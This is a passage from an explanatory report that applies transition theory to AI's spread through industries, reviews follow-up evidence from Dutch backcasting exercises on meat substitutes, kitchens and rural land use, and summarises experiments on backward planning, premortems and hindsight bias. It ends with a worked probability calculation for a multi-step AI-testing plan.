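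| De-alignment and re-alignment | Large, sudden and from several directions | Several, none of them ready | Lose faith and stop investing | Americans move from horses to cars |

British shipping shows why timing matters. Steamships were confined to rivers and harbours until 1838, when the government began paying for steamships to carry mail. The subsidised mail routes gave engineers a place to improve them. When famine and political upheaval drove Europeans to emigrate in the late 1840s, steamships were good enough to carry many of them. If the emigrants had left twenty years earlier, they would presumably have gone by sail. The Suez Canal, which sailing ships could not use, opened in 1869, and steam replaced sail over the next two decades, although sailing-ship builders responded with more masts and larger hulls.

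In the Dutch case, the people applying pressure had no rival system to offer. Doctors found in the 1850s that disease was more common where cesspools overflowed, but city governments did little. Then industrial workers crowded into slums, Pasteur's work on microbes explained the infections, and more people gained the vote, which gave politicians a reason to care about working-class streets. The Hague built sewers in 1893, about forty years after the doctors' first warnings, and the same city governments stayed in charge throughout.

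The factory case may be the most useful for thinking about AI. Owners first used electricity for lighting and for fans that removed dust. Their machines still stood in rows because belts connected them to a shaft turned by a steam engine. Electric motors supplied 5 percent of the power in American industry in 1899 and 25 percent in 1909. A machine with its own motor could stand wherever the work required, and engineers gradually redesigned the whole factory to take advantage of this. Ford's assembly line followed in 1913. An office that uses AI to draft the same reports for the same meetings is at a similar stage to the factories that used electricity only for lights and fans.

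Geels and Schot also expect pathways to follow one another. If pressure builds slowly, incumbents may first change direction, then adopt new components, and finally lose control if neither is enough. They describe the pathways as ideal types, and two of their four illustrative cases mix pathways. They classify the car case as a mixture of de-alignment and two substitutions, and they find some substitution in the sewer case too. A planner should therefore not expect a current case to fit one pathway neatly.

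### Three places to put AI

Researchers who apply the theory to AI disagree about where AI belongs in it.

*Patterns in management research on artificial intelligence* (Dahlke and Ebersberger, 2025) mapped 10,036 publications from a 25-year period, using a statistical method that groups texts by topic. It found 71 topics and a "strong but myopic" focus on what the technology can do. It also found that researchers responded late to major shifts in the technology. A related analysis, evidently of the same 10,036 publications, used the multi-level perspective and treated AI as an innovation entering existing industries. Its topic networks pointed to two possible outcomes, in which AI either fits into industrial regimes and stabilises them or replaces them. Both could happen at once, because a general-purpose technology may never settle on a single dominant design.

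That finding is plausible, but it uses academic literature as a proxy for what businesses do. If researchers react late to new technology, as Dahlke and Ebersberger found, the proxy is least reliable for the areas of AI that are changing fastest.

*From Niche to Regime* (Deimann and Lukács, 2026; first circulated in 2025) compares calls for "openness" in AI for education and science with the earlier open education and open science movements, whose supporters also struggled to turn open practices into system-wide change. It finds a persistent gap between the levels. The landscape is full of aspirations about democratising knowledge and niches produce open tools, but educational institutions carry on in their own way. A free AI tutor, for example, does not change a school if the timetable, exams and purchasing rules stay the same. Deimann and Lukács recommend investing in open infrastructure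 and writing policies to suit each setting. Because their study interprets past and present debates, it can suggest where openness stalls but cannot show that these measures would solve the problem.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) treats AI as an emerging regime in its own right. In this account, finance pays for infrastructure such as chips and data centres, infrastructure determines which capabilities developers can produce, and capabilities make productivity gains possible without guaranteeing them. Expected gains then attract more finance. The danger is misalignment, in which one part grows faster than the others can support. For example, investors might pay for data centres expecting gains that arrive late or never, and the companies that built them might then automate jobs hastily to justify the cost.

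Herrera illustrates the argument with Spain and Chile. Spain has the support of European funding and regulation, and Chile has one of the strongest AI policy programmes in Latin America, but both depend on foreign chips, cloud services and frontier models. A country can therefore adopt AI widely while controlling little of it. Herrera presents the framework as conceptual and the two countries as illustrations, so nobody has yet tested it against data. Its main value for planners is the warning that governments have more influence over a large AI facility before investors, users and suppliers depend on it.

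The word "regime" fits AI only partly. For Geels and Schot, a regime has stable, well-understood rules. AI has plenty of sunk investment, but its technical methods and the laws governing it are still changing quickly.

### Who is sheltering whom?

In the classic story, outsiders with little money develop a novelty that incumbents ignore, but advanced AI comes largely from some of the richest companies in the world. *Why open AI systems are actually closed and why this matters* (2024) describes substantial industry concentration in developing and deploying large-scale AI, which claims about "open" AI often omit.

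Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the closest thing to a niche. But they also have support that a small network of enthusiasts would have had trouble organising. According to the Institute of Global Politics' *Openness as Antidote*, dozens of technology companies signed a letter in July 2026 urging the US administration not to restrict open models prematurely after a security breach.

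A defender of the theory can reasonably reply that a niche is defined by protection from ordinary market selection, and AI developers have had plenty of it. Investors have paid for models that lost money for years, much as the British government paid for mail steamers. The developers are also outsiders to most of the fields they are entering. Google, an incumbent in web search, is a newcomer in hospitals. Similarly, the electric utilities that backed trams were powerful companies from one field helping to overturn another.

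This preserves the concept of a niche but changes the advice that follows from it. Supporters of niches usually want governments to shelter new practices until they are strong enough to compete. AI developers don't need that help, unlike practices meant to govern AI, such as independent testing, or to soften its effects, such as wage insurance.

### Many regimes at once

Geels studied shipping, urban transport and factories separately, but a single AI model can enter law, medicine, teaching and accounting in the same month. AI looks like part of the landscape to a head teacher, who can do nothing to slow it down, but to the model's developer, or a legislature that could regulate it, AI is something people are choosing to build.

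Both descriptions can be true, because a technology can appear on two levels. In the factory case, Geels and Schot list electricity, which was spreading throughout society, as a landscape development, and they treat the electric motor as a niche innovation that entered factories. The risk is that "landscape" becomes a label for whatever the analyst has not explained. *The multi-level perspective on sustainability transitions*, Geels's reply to seven criticisms, addresses the objection that the landscape is a residual category of this kind. Planners should be especially careful, because once they put something in the landscape, they stop treating it as something people could decide.

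Schot has since helped to extend the theory to changes that span many systems. Davies and Schot (2026), in *Deep Transitions*, connect such changes through meta-rules, which guide people in several systems at once. In the industrial age, for example, farmers, manufacturers and shipping companies all came to follow the rule "replace muscle with fossil fuel". The first deep transition produced industrial society. Davies and Schot envisage a second that would reorganise energy, food, transport and other systems for sustainability and social equity.

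A similar rule for AI might be "let the model do the work and have a person check it". If lawyers, doctors and civil servants all adopt it, they will share its weaknesses, such as a shortage of people who can still do the work well enough to check it. A planner who backcasts for hospitals alone could overlook that shortage by assuming that hospitals can hire checkers from elsewhere.

The extension suits AI's breadth better than its speed, because industrialisation took generations. Davies and Schot also call for more empirical testing of the framework. Researchers have not settled how the original theory handles several systems. *The Multi-level Perspective on Sustainability Transitions* (2026), a textbook chapter, lists multi-system interaction and the reorientation of incumbents among seven current research topics. Both are among the areas where AI fits the theory least well.

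### Translation as a test case

Translation is a fair sector to test the perspective on, because it has used machines for longer than most professions have. Its regime includes agencies, freelance translators, clients, professional qualifications, and courts, which in many countries accept only translations signed by a certified translator.

Machine translation passes all four tests of readiness. Developers have converged on neural networks, large technology companies support them, and the cost per word is close to zero. Google was already translating more than 100 billion words a day in 2016, far more than all the world's professional translators could have managed. The pathways then offer these readings:

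- **Transformation:** agencies have a machine write the first draft and pay translators to correct it. The companies and their clients stay the same.
- **Reconfiguration:** clients build translation into their publishing software, and agencies turn into specialists who check the riskiest passages.
- **Technological substitution:** clients paste the text into a general AI model and stop calling agencies.
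- **De-alignment and re-alignment:** agencies lose faith before anyone knows what will replace them. This fits worst, since a capable replacement already exists.

There is some truth in the first three, but the variables meant to distinguish between them fail to do so. Whether the innovation is symbiotic or competitive depends on whom it affects. The same model is a useful addition for an agency, which can handle more work with it, and a competitor for the freelancer whose rate per word has fallen.

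Timing is a bigger problem, because the test is whether the innovation was ready when the pressure arrived. In the shipping case, the innovation was the steamship, and the pressure came from emigration and a canal. In translation, cheap AI is both the innovation and most of the pressure, so the answer is always yes. The growth of online text is a separate landscape change, but for years it brought translators more work.

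The outcome may not fit either. Geels and Schot define a transition as a change from one regime to another. If people translate with the same assistant that writes their emails and checks their contracts, the translation regime could end without a new one taking its place.

Governments funded research on machine translation from the 1950s, long before the technology was good enough to sell widely. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and tested it mainly on translation. Translation was therefore a niche for general AI before general AI threatened translators. The theory explains this part of the history well, because successful innovations often move from a small market into larger ones.

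### What the critics say

An analyst could make the classification fit better by dividing translation into parts and labeling restaurant menus as substitution, product manuals as reconfiguration, and court documents as transformation. But the fit would improve only because she had adjusted the boundaries until each part matched a category.

In 2004, Frans Berkhout and colleagues complained that it was unclear how to apply the levels to real cases. A switch from coal to gas changes the regime if the regime is the fuel, but only changes an input if the regime is the whole electricity system. Geels and Schot reply that analysts should choose the object of study before applying the three levels to it. They add that a change counts as a transition only if it extends beyond one industry to users, policies and cultural meanings. The unit of analysis is also part of why Geels, in *Disruption and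 low-carbon system transformation*, finds Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation too limited for changes of whole systems.

This is sensible advice for a historian but less helpful to a planner, because she does not yet know how far the change will reach, and different boundaries lead her to expect different futures. The vocabulary adds to the confusion. In *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) find that people use terms such as "tipping point" and "socio-technical transition" interchangeably, and often assume that the changes are abrupt and irreversible. Trams spread through American cities in about a decade, but that change was later reversed.

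Another long-standing complaint concerns power. Adrian Smith and colleagues wrote in 2005 that the approach was "overly functionalistic" and left too little room for what people choose to do. Geels and Schot reply that landscape pressure has no effect until somebody notices it and acts, as the Dutch doctors did. They add that detailed case studies are full of lobbying and bargaining, which one-page summaries leave out. Both points are fair, but knowing that a struggle will take place does not help predict who will win it, and with AI the incumbents may capture the innovations meant to restrain them. Geels gave power more attention in his later work on the British coal companies.

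The hardest criticism to answer is that researchers chose their cases in hindsight, studying the steamship and the car because they succeeded. Geels and Schot acknowledge that their examples describe successful transitions and that nothing guarantees a new regime. Their cases do include failed innovations, such as a Dutch system that used steam pumps to suck waste through underground pipes, but none in which a regime came under heavy pressure and survived intact. Without such cases, nobody can say how often a ready innovation and a strong landscape shock produce a transition, so the theory is a good source of questions about AI but offers very little basis for estimating how likely a transition is.

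### Adding the levels to a backcast

Geels and Schot hold that no transition is planned and coordinated from the outset, and that coordination comes later, as different groups align their visions and activities. If they are right, a backcaster should not expect other people to carry out her schedule. Her pathway is more useful as a proposal that might help them align, and she will have to revise it as they respond.

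She can also use the theory to look for missing steps. Geels and Schot sort a regime's rules into regulative rules, such as laws, normative rules, such as duties and roles, and cognitive rules, such as beliefs about what the problem is. The backcast for office workers called for a law, an agency and a source of money, all of which concern formal rules and organisations. It left out two ways the scheme could fail even with every law in place. People who have always supported themselves might be unwilling to claim the payments, and officials might go on treating job losses as temporary long after the jobs had gone for good.

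Timing matters most, because a backcaster can set a date for a law but not for a landscape shock. In the example of the independent testing body, the three-year validation of the tests could start as late as the end of 2029. Suppose a serious AI accident in early 2030 makes legislators suddenly want to act. If validation began at the start of 2027, they have tests they can write into law. If the planner waited as long as the plan allowed, validation has only just started, and legislators will probably turn to whatever procedures the developers already use, which would be a transformation that leaves the incumbents in charge.

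She can adapt the four signs of readiness to check her progress before then. Have evaluators agreed on a standard method? Do any powerful organisations support it? Is each test getting cheaper and more accurate? Have evaluators used it on more than a handful of new models? If most answers are no, waiting until the end of 2029 to start validation means betting that no such accident will happen before the tests are ready at the end of 2032.

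## Have backcasting studies changed decisions?

A backcast can have four kinds of effect, which are easy to confuse. Participants may learn something. They may form new networks that keep working together and find funding to do so. People with power may make different decisions than they would have without the exercise. Those decisions may then change what happens in the world. None of these effects guarantees the next. An official can learn a lot about testing AI models at a workshop and stay in touch with the researchers she met there, but her ministry may still do exactly what it had already planned.

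Few evaluators have waited long enough to see the later effects. Quist did in his 2007 thesis, which examined three Dutch exercises on food and farming five to ten years later. He interviewed participants and organisers, traced the projects that followed, and recorded who took part and who paid. The longest earlier follow-up he cites came only three years after the exercises it examined.

### Replacing meat

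The Dutch government's Sustainable Technology Development programme ran an exercise on meat from 1993 to 1996. Its staff wanted foods made from plants or microbes that people would happily buy instead of meat. Some members of the national agricultural research council opposed looking for substitutes at all. They accepted the topic only after long discussions and a change of name from "alternative protein sources" to the more neutral-sounding "novel protein foods".

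Consultants proposed a budget of 3 to 3.5 million guilders (about €1.5 million). Three ministries and three companies, including Unilever, funded the project, and nine research groups did the work. They narrowed fifteen categories of food and technology to seven products, made from sources such as peas, lupins and moulds, and estimated that each would put 10 to 30 times less strain on the environment than pork.

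The vision was that these foods would replace 40 percent of the meat eaten in the Netherlands. The thesis gives 2035 as the target year, with 5 percent by 2005, while Quist's lecture slides, *Backcasting for sustainable futures and system innovations* (2007), give 2040. Many participants thought 5 percent would be easy to reach, but far fewer thought 40 percent was achievable. Some participants in the project's consumer workshops wanted to discuss simply eating less meat, but the project's fixed aims did not allow it.

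The largest follow-up was Profetas, a research programme that ran from 1999 to 2004 with fifteen doctoral and postdoctoral projects, nearly 50 people and a budget of about 3 million guilders. Five companies and a food research institute together contributed 300,000 guilders of that, so around nine-tenths of the money was public. The researchers concentrated on the green pea and dropped the 40 percent target. Three of the companies left during the programme for reasons unrelated to the research. One was Boekos, then the main Dutch producer of meat alternatives, whose new owner closed all non-meat operations.

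Another company, DSM, developed a protein ingredient from mould. It postponed the launch in late 2004 because a supermarket price war had made meat cheap.

Officials at the Ministry of the Environment found the project's results "too academic and too elaborate" for making policy. They turned the vision into smaller tasks, such as promoting vegetarian food that was already on sale. In 2001 responsibility for food consumption moved to the Ministry of Agriculture, which had put 400,000 guilders into Profetas. The ministry later decided to leave the new foods to the market, partly because its officials increasingly realized that these might compete with meat.

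### Three kitchens of 2050

Researchers at Delft University of Technology ran the household exercise between 1998 and 2000. It was one of nine in a European project that received about €2 million from the EU. Eighteen people from companies, government, research and interest groups came to the first workshop and discussed how people could eat sustainably in 2050. Twenty-two came to the second, fourteen months later, and about 60 percent of them had attended the first.

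The researchers turned the participants' ideas into three visions. In one, a high-tech kitchen orders its own food and reuses heat and water. In another, a neighbourhood centre combines a supermarket with a restaurant, and many homes have little more than a microwave and a small fridge. In the third, people grow much of their own food.

Participants then helped write three funding proposals: for appliances to cook the new protein foods, better links between kitchens and food suppliers, and sustainable eating out. Funders rejected all three, although one funder had paid for a fuller version of the eating-out proposal. New owners took over Boekos and the kitchen manufacturer Atag, the two companies most interested in continuing, and sustainability stopped being a priority at both. Little remained apart from a graduate student's project and some teaching material.

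The high-tech kitchen vision included an "intelligent front door" that could accept deliveries when nobody was home, and Siemens did later put such a door on the market. The company appears to have developed it independently of the exercise and without the environmental purpose. An evaluator who checked only which parts of the vision had come true would have counted the door as a success for the exercise.

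### Farms with several uses

The exercise on rural land was also part of the government programme and ran from 1993 to 1997. In its vision, farmers would combine food production with nature conservation, recreation, water supply or energy on the same land. The researchers considered two regions, the Flevoland polders and Winterswijk in the east. They chose Winterswijk partly because people there were enthusiastic and local interests already worked together in a joint body.

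The researchers asked local organisations about their goals and drew maps showing that much of the area could combine five to ten uses. They also designed three types of farm. A steering group of twenty stakeholders then took formal charge, and several, including a bank, an energy company and a water company, offered money.

At the end of 1997 the province of Gelderland took over the follow-up and contributed about €5 million in staff time and funds. The associated research cost another €2.5 million, and the Ministry of Agriculture paid two-thirds of that. The minister voiced support, but no separate budget followed, so the organisers had to apply for money project by project and could not start until late 1999.

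Some of the projects went ahead. Fourteen farmers brought back more varied pastures and crops, and eight farmers and landowners grew fruit, nuts and mushrooms alongside timber. Others stalled. Farmers were going to collect and filter rainwater for the water company, but nobody could settle who owned the water or whether the company would pay for it. A pig farmer who had been willing to build a low-emission, energy-producing stable decided against it after an outbreak of swine fever.

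### Separating the effects

Quist concluded that the protein and land-use exercises had considerable follow-up and the household exercise very little. Even the two successful exercises had produced only niches, not a new way of feeding the country or managing the countryside. The table sorts his findings by type of effect.

| Exercise | Learning | New networks | Changed decisions | Changed outcomes |
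|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein foods | Food technologists began to see processing, as well as farming, as a source of environmental damage | Profetas, company research and vegetarian campaigns | Probably the topic of a national research programme | No clear shift away from meat |
| Household food | Participants learned that eating out has a larger environmental impact than eating at home | Three alliances, which dissolved when their proposals failed | None found | None found |
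| Land use | A regional water board came to take combined land use into account | The Gelderland programme and projects in other regions | Probably a plan for eastern Winterswijk | New practices on a small number of farms |

The evidence for networks is the strongest because contracts and budgets leave records. For learning, the evidence comes largely from interviews in which people recalled, years later, what they had learned.

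In 1995, the Dutch national research council decided to fund a multidisciplinary programme on an environmental problem. The chair of the government's backcasting programme belonged to the small group that discussed topics, and the group recommended building on the backcasting programme's results. The backcast therefore seems to have influenced what the council studied, but without it the council would presumably have spent the money on some other environmental problem.

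The plan for eastern Winterswijk is the best candidate for a decision changed by backcasting. Dutch plans of this kind usually made farming less intensive but kept a single use for each piece of land, whereas this one encouraged combined uses. Quist cites two interviewees for this difference. One of them, Oskar de Kuijer, had managed the backcast, and his consultancy repeated the method for the plan. He knew the process well but also had a reason to credit the method.

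Adding up the money spent on follow-up activities would exaggerate the backcast's effect. The land-use list includes a later scheme, with a budget of about €300 million, to make room for a river in the Noordwaard. Its planners used the idea of combined land use, but the government funded it to prevent floods. Attributing the whole budget to the backcast would also make the other activities on the list look trivial.

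### Why two exercises led somewhere

Quist links the difference to several features of the exercises, including whether senior people protected them. The protein and land-use projects had this protection. For example, when the Ministry of Agriculture resisted the land-use project, the project already had the backing of a programme that five ministries had set up. The household exercise took place at a university and had no such protector.

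The successful projects also had champions, people who promoted the vision among their own contacts. Hans Linsen, a former director of Unilever's Dutch research laboratory, promoted protein foods in the food industry, and de Kuijer did the same for land use. Nobody promoted the household visions. The researcher who ran the workshops could not, because he had to stay neutral between the three.

Co-funding and strong involvement helped too, plausibly because people who have put in money or months of work have something to lose if a project stops. But this applies mainly to organisations that can continue the project. The protein project had plenty of follow-up even though consumer and environmental groups had little influence on it.

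Finally, each successful exercise had a single vision. Several visions may divide the supporters, leaving each vision with too few to survive if a proposal is rejected. But participants in the household exercise learned by comparing the three kitchens and the values behind them. A planner may therefore have to choose between an exercise that teaches people more and one they will act on.

Protection from above also has a drawback. Pesch and Quist (2010), in *Sustainable innovation backcasting and participatory decision making*, point out that the people with enough influence to create new institutions are generally also those who depend most on the existing ones. The Ministry of Agriculture, for example, helped pay for research on replacing meat, but its support weakened as officials saw the threat to the meat industry.

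### What three cases can support

The protein and land-use exercises had all five of these features, and the household exercise had none. The pattern looks convincing, but nobody can tell from these cases which features mattered. Support for follow-up alone could explain the results. The two successful exercises came from the same government programme, which made follow-up one of its main aims. The household exercise depended on an EU research grant, and the EU refused to fund follow-up as a core objective.

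The researchers picked Winterswijk because people there were already keen, and keen people are more likely to offer money, join steering groups and become champions. Their enthusiasm may therefore have led to both the backcast and the actions that followed, with the backcast giving them a good occasion to do what they already wanted.

All three exercises concerned food and farming in one small, rich country during the same decade. Quist also did not compare them with similar groups that planned differently. Even within the protein project, he found it hard to tell in hindsight which steps came from working backward and which from ordinary forward planning. Two ministries and a multinational that hire nine research groups for two years might get a follow-up programme even without backcasting.

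Quist was also an insider. He had worked on the protein project since 1994 and ran the household exercise. Philip Vergragt, one of his thesis supervisors, had helped shape the government programme and was also one of his interviewees. In his favour, Quist disclosed his role and reported his own exercise as the failure.

He was less strict about Valess, a meat substitute made from milk that the dairy company Campina launched in 2005. Campina had taken part in one of the protein project's consumer workshops, but an independent cook invented the product and sold Campina his patent. According to a note in the thesis, nothing confirmed a link with the project. Even so, both the thesis and the slides list Valess under follow-up and spin-off.

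### The protein vision since 2007

Meat alternatives had less than 5 percent of the Dutch market in the mid-2000s, so the vision had apparently missed its 2005 target. But sales were growing by 10 to 15 percent a year. At that rate, meat alternatives would have grown from 5 percent to 40 percent of a constant-sized market in 15 to 22 years, between 2020 and 2027.

Nothing like that has happened. In the early 2020s the Dutch ate roughly 75 kilograms of meat per person a year, measured by carcass weight, not much less than in 2005. The target year, 2035, is still nine years away, but reaching 40 percent by then would take much faster change than any in the past two decades.

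A milder version of the idea has become policy. By 2022 the Dutch government had adopted the aim that plants should supply half of the protein people eat by 2030, up from about two-fifths. The researchers of the 1990s may have helped make that aim respectable. But climate targets, nitrogen pollution and health advice are all reasons to adopt it, and any of them could have persuaded ministers without a backcast.

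Unilever helped to fund the original project but then showed little interest in making meat alternatives. In 2018 it bought a Dutch producer, The Vegetarian Butcher, and in 2025 it agreed to sell that business to Vivera, another Dutch brand, which by then belonged to JBS, the world's largest meat company. Meat alternatives are now sold in shops, but some are a side business of the meat industry they were meant to shrink.

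### Evidence from other exercises

Quist, Thissen and Vergragt published the research as a journal article, *The impact and spinn-off of participatory backcasting: from vision to niche* (2011). According to Quist's *Research Profile*, the article covers backcasting for food and land use, so it appears to draw on the same exercises and should not count as a second, independent result.

Van der Voorn, Quist and colleagues (2023) made a wider comparison in *Advancing participatory backcasting for climate change adaptation planning*. They evaluated the inputs and settings, process and methods, results, and impact of ten cases of planning for climate change in Africa, Europe and North America. Every case used backcasting or a similar vision-based method, so the comparison can show how such projects differ from each other but not what planners would have done without one. Among other improvements,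 they recommend doing more to help decision-makers use the results, which suggests that the step from network to decision was still a weak point sixteen years after the thesis.

Gharde and colleagues' review of the Tyndall scenarios measures outcomes directly, but a match or mismatch between the scenarios' figures and the actual ones does not show whether any minister acted on the scenarios.

Local Agenda 21, another kind of local planning, offers a rough comparison. Municipalities in many countries drew up sustainability plans with their residents under this name after the 1992 UN conference in Rio de Janeiro. Quist, Wittmayer and colleagues report in *Combining backcasting and transition management in the community arena* that these efforts involved more citizens than ever before but did not get beyond flagship projects. One explanation they cite is that the processes had no formal power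 to make decisions. If so, whether a group plans backward from a goal or forward from the present may matter less than whether anyone has to act on the plan.

### How an evaluator could tell

To claim that a backcast changed a decision, an evaluator needs some idea of what would have happened without it. The simplest way to get one is to ask the decision-makers beforehand what they plan to do. For example, before a labour ministry runs a backcast on workers who lose their jobs to AI, its officials could write down which bills they expect to introduce, when, and how much funding they expect to request. If they later introduce a wage insurance bill that was not on the list, the exercise may have contributed, but if the bill was already listed, the exercise can at most have changed its content or timing.

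This would not rule out other causes, such as a recession that began the month after the workshop. Ruling those out requires a comparison group. The Dutch researchers nearly had one, because they interviewed people in two regions before choosing Winterswijk. If they had found several pairs of equally keen regions and randomly chosen one from each pair for the backcast, they could have compared the regions' later land-use plans. A single pair would prove little, since one outbreak of swine fever could hide any effect.

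An evaluator would also have to wait years to see whether a backcast led to funded work. Profetas started about three years after the protein exercise ended, and the gap for the land-use projects was about two years. At the same pace, an AI backcast that finishes in December 2026 would lead to funded work in late 2028 or 2029, but in the example of the independent testing body, work on the legislation had to begin by the end of 2027.

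## Does planning backward reveal steps that planning forward misses?

The Dutch exercises cannot show what planning backward added, because the projects also brought money, meetings and enthusiastic people. Psychologists can isolate its effect by giving people the same task and changing only the order in which they plan it.

### Counting the steps

Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, ran four experiments that they describe as the first such tests. They randomly assigned people to plan backward from the end, forward from the present, or with no instruction about order, and then asked when they would finish. The first two experiments used imaginary tasks: getting ready for a date, and writing a 12-page paper within two weeks. In the other two, people chose a real project of their own with a firm deadline. The participants were students in the first three experiments and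 people recruited online in the fourth.

| Task | People | Steps listed (backward / forward / no instruction) | Predicted time to spare (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 232 | 12.9 / 11.8 / 11.4 | 31 / 43 / 45 minutes |
| School paper | 136 | 14.6 / 14.2 / 14.6 | 2.3 / 3.4 / 3.8 days |
| Own project, students | 147 | 6.8 / 5.7 / 6.4 | 2.8 / 3.9 / 4.0 days |
| Own project, online sample | 187 | 6.9 / 6.3 / 7.3 | 2.6 / 4.1 / 3.3 days |

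In every experiment, people who planned backward expected to finish closer to the deadline. The average difference was modest, at 0.39 standard deviations, but it matters because people usually expect to finish sooner than they do.

In the fourth experiment, Wiese and colleagues asked people two weeks later when they had finished. Among the 125 who had finished, forward planners did so 1.9 days later than they had predicted, people without instructions 1.2 days later, and backward planners only 0.2 days later. Wiese and colleagues attribute the backward planners' accuracy to more cautious predictions, but backward planners predicted finishing 2.8 days early, almost the same as the 3.0 days predicted by people without instructions. Backward planners were more accurate than that group mainly because they finished sooner, and that difference could be due to chance.

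The evidence that backward planning reveals missed steps is weaker. Backward planners listed significantly more steps only in the date experiment, where the gain was little more than one step on a list of about twelve. Wiese and colleagues report a pooled effect of 0.21 standard deviations for steps, but their table's figures for the fourth experiment are nearly identical to those for the first. Using the fourth experiment's own averages lowers the pooled effect to about 0.15, which chance could plausibly explain. Nobody checked whether the extra steps were necessary.

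In three of the four experiments, backward planners gave higher ratings than other participants to statements about insight, such as that the exercise had made them think of steps they would otherwise have missed. In the school-paper experiment they did so even though they listed no more steps than other people. Their steps may have been better, but nobody scored the quality of the lists. People leaving a backcasting workshop could be just as sure that they had found missing steps, so an evaluator should compare the plans instead of asking the participants.

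In the third experiment, Wiese and colleagues excluded 17 people who predicted that they would finish after their deadline. The results therefore cannot show whether planning backward helps people notice that they can't meet a deadline, which is much of what a planner wants from a backcast.

### More motivated, but not better informed

In *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*, Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017) asked whether planning direction affects how hard people try. According to KQED's *How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School*, they ran five studies with about 300 students in all. Backward planners were more motivated, more confident of success and less worried about time than forward planners. In one study, students who planned backward for a real exam also scored higher on it.

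Two of the experiments could not have revealed a missing step, because everyone received the same 15 activities and only had to put them in order. In one, 53 American students planned for an exam, and in the other, 60 students in China planned for an imaginary job interview (Iasevoli, 2018, *Teach Students to Plan in Reverse, Study Suggests*). In other experiments the students came up with their own steps, and the gain in motivation remained. Park and colleagues attribute this gain to a clearer view of the tasks, but they measured clarity by asking students how clear their plans felt.

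In a master's thesis from Vienna, *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning*, Ünlü (2024) tried to reproduce that result with 104 people. They planned a company event, either one month or six months away, by ordering nineteen given activities. Backward planners did not find their plans clearer than forward planners did, and they rated the planning as harder (4.8 compared with 3.4 on a seven-point scale). They felt more confident and less short of time, especially when the event was six months away. Ünlü chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of 0.9 standard deviations, so she could easily have missed a smaller gain in clarity.

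The experiments in *Started from the future now we're here* (Boulton, 2019) come closer to backcasting, because the students began by describing a vision of their future selves. Planning backward sometimes raised motivation when the vision was short-term, but not when it was long-term. Boulton calls the findings "relatively inconsistent" and warns companies against overselling such exercises.

Researchers also disagree about whether planning backward makes people think about obstacles. The Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?* explains the results of Park and colleagues by saying that people who start at the goal assume they reached it, whereas people who plan forward have to consider what might stop them. But Wiese and colleagues found that backward planners expected more trouble than forward planners in two of their four experiments and about the same amount in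 the others. If the first explanation is right, a backcast could make officials more confident about meeting a tight deadline without giving them any new reason for confidence.

### The 30 percent claim

Backcasters often ask participants to imagine that the desired future has already arrived. A popular statistic seems to support this practice. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, a 2007 Harvard Business Review article, the psychologist Gary Klein cites 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington and reports that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

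The 1989 study does not support the word "correctly". Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in the study gave about 30 percent more reasons, but Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess how good the reasons were. Someone who lists thirteen reasons instead of ten has not necessarily predicted anything better. The study also compared an event that people treated as certain with one that might happen, so the extra reasons may come from the certainty rather than from looking back.

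Rollier and Turner (1992), in *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, tested a similar idea by giving 64 professional planners simulated business problems. The planners produced more ideas when scenarios described future events as if they had already happened, but according to Ünlü, the ideas were not necessarily better.

Better evidence comes from premortems, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. Collins describes an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016) with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, and to improve it. Experts scored the results. Teams that ran a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and were better at spotting serious problems that the people on the real project had missed.

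Backcasting lacks this kind of evidence, because here judges assessed what the teams found and could compare it with what had really gone wrong. Unlike most backcasters, though, the teams imagined failure rather than success. In another experiment that Collins describes, 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown, and imagining that it had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons. A group that finishes a backcast could run a premortem on it the same afternoon.

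### Why a good story feels likely

When a planner adds steps to a chain of events, the chain becomes less probable because more things have to happen, but it can also become more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break, and their estimate was about three times as high, even though a break that follows an invasion is only one of the ways a break could happen.

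A backcast supplies a reason at every step, and imagining the end state may by itself make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. Each group then thought its imagined winner was more likely to win than the other group did.

*Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review by Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs, reports that when people look back on real events, they mistake the ease of understanding an outcome for evidence that it was always likely. They also fix on one explanation and neglect others that are just as reasonable. A backcaster who imagines looking back from 2035 may make the same mistakes about an outcome that has not happened yet.

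As a remedy, Roese and Vohs suggest explaining how outcomes that did not happen could have happened, according to a summary by the Kellogg School of Management (2012). For a backcast, that means starting from the same present and writing an equally detailed story in which the goal is not reached. This may not be enough. Wiese and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people imagined problems or alternative scenarios but did not change their predictions.

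### Seven steps at 80 percent

Multiplication is a useful check on a persuasive story. Suppose a planner splits the legislation for the independent AI testing body into drafting, passing and funding, which brings the plan to seven steps. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all seven succeed is

0.8^7 ≈ 0.21

or about 21 percent. To have an 80 percent chance overall, the planner would need each step to be about 97 percent likely.

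The steps are probably not independent. If one factor, such as a committed government, decided them all, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance that all of them succeed would be 80 percent. If success at one step made the next harder, for example because a strict law provoked a fight over funding, the chance could be well below 21 percent. The planner can account for this by estimating each step's chance assuming all the earlier ones have succeeded, then multiplying the estimates. This method is correct whether or not the steps are independent.

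But 21 percent is the chance of completing this pathway, not the chance of reaching the goal. A government might give the power to an existing regulator instead, or several countries might set up a joint body. With three separate pathways, each with a 21 percent chance and independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.21)^3 ≈ 0.51

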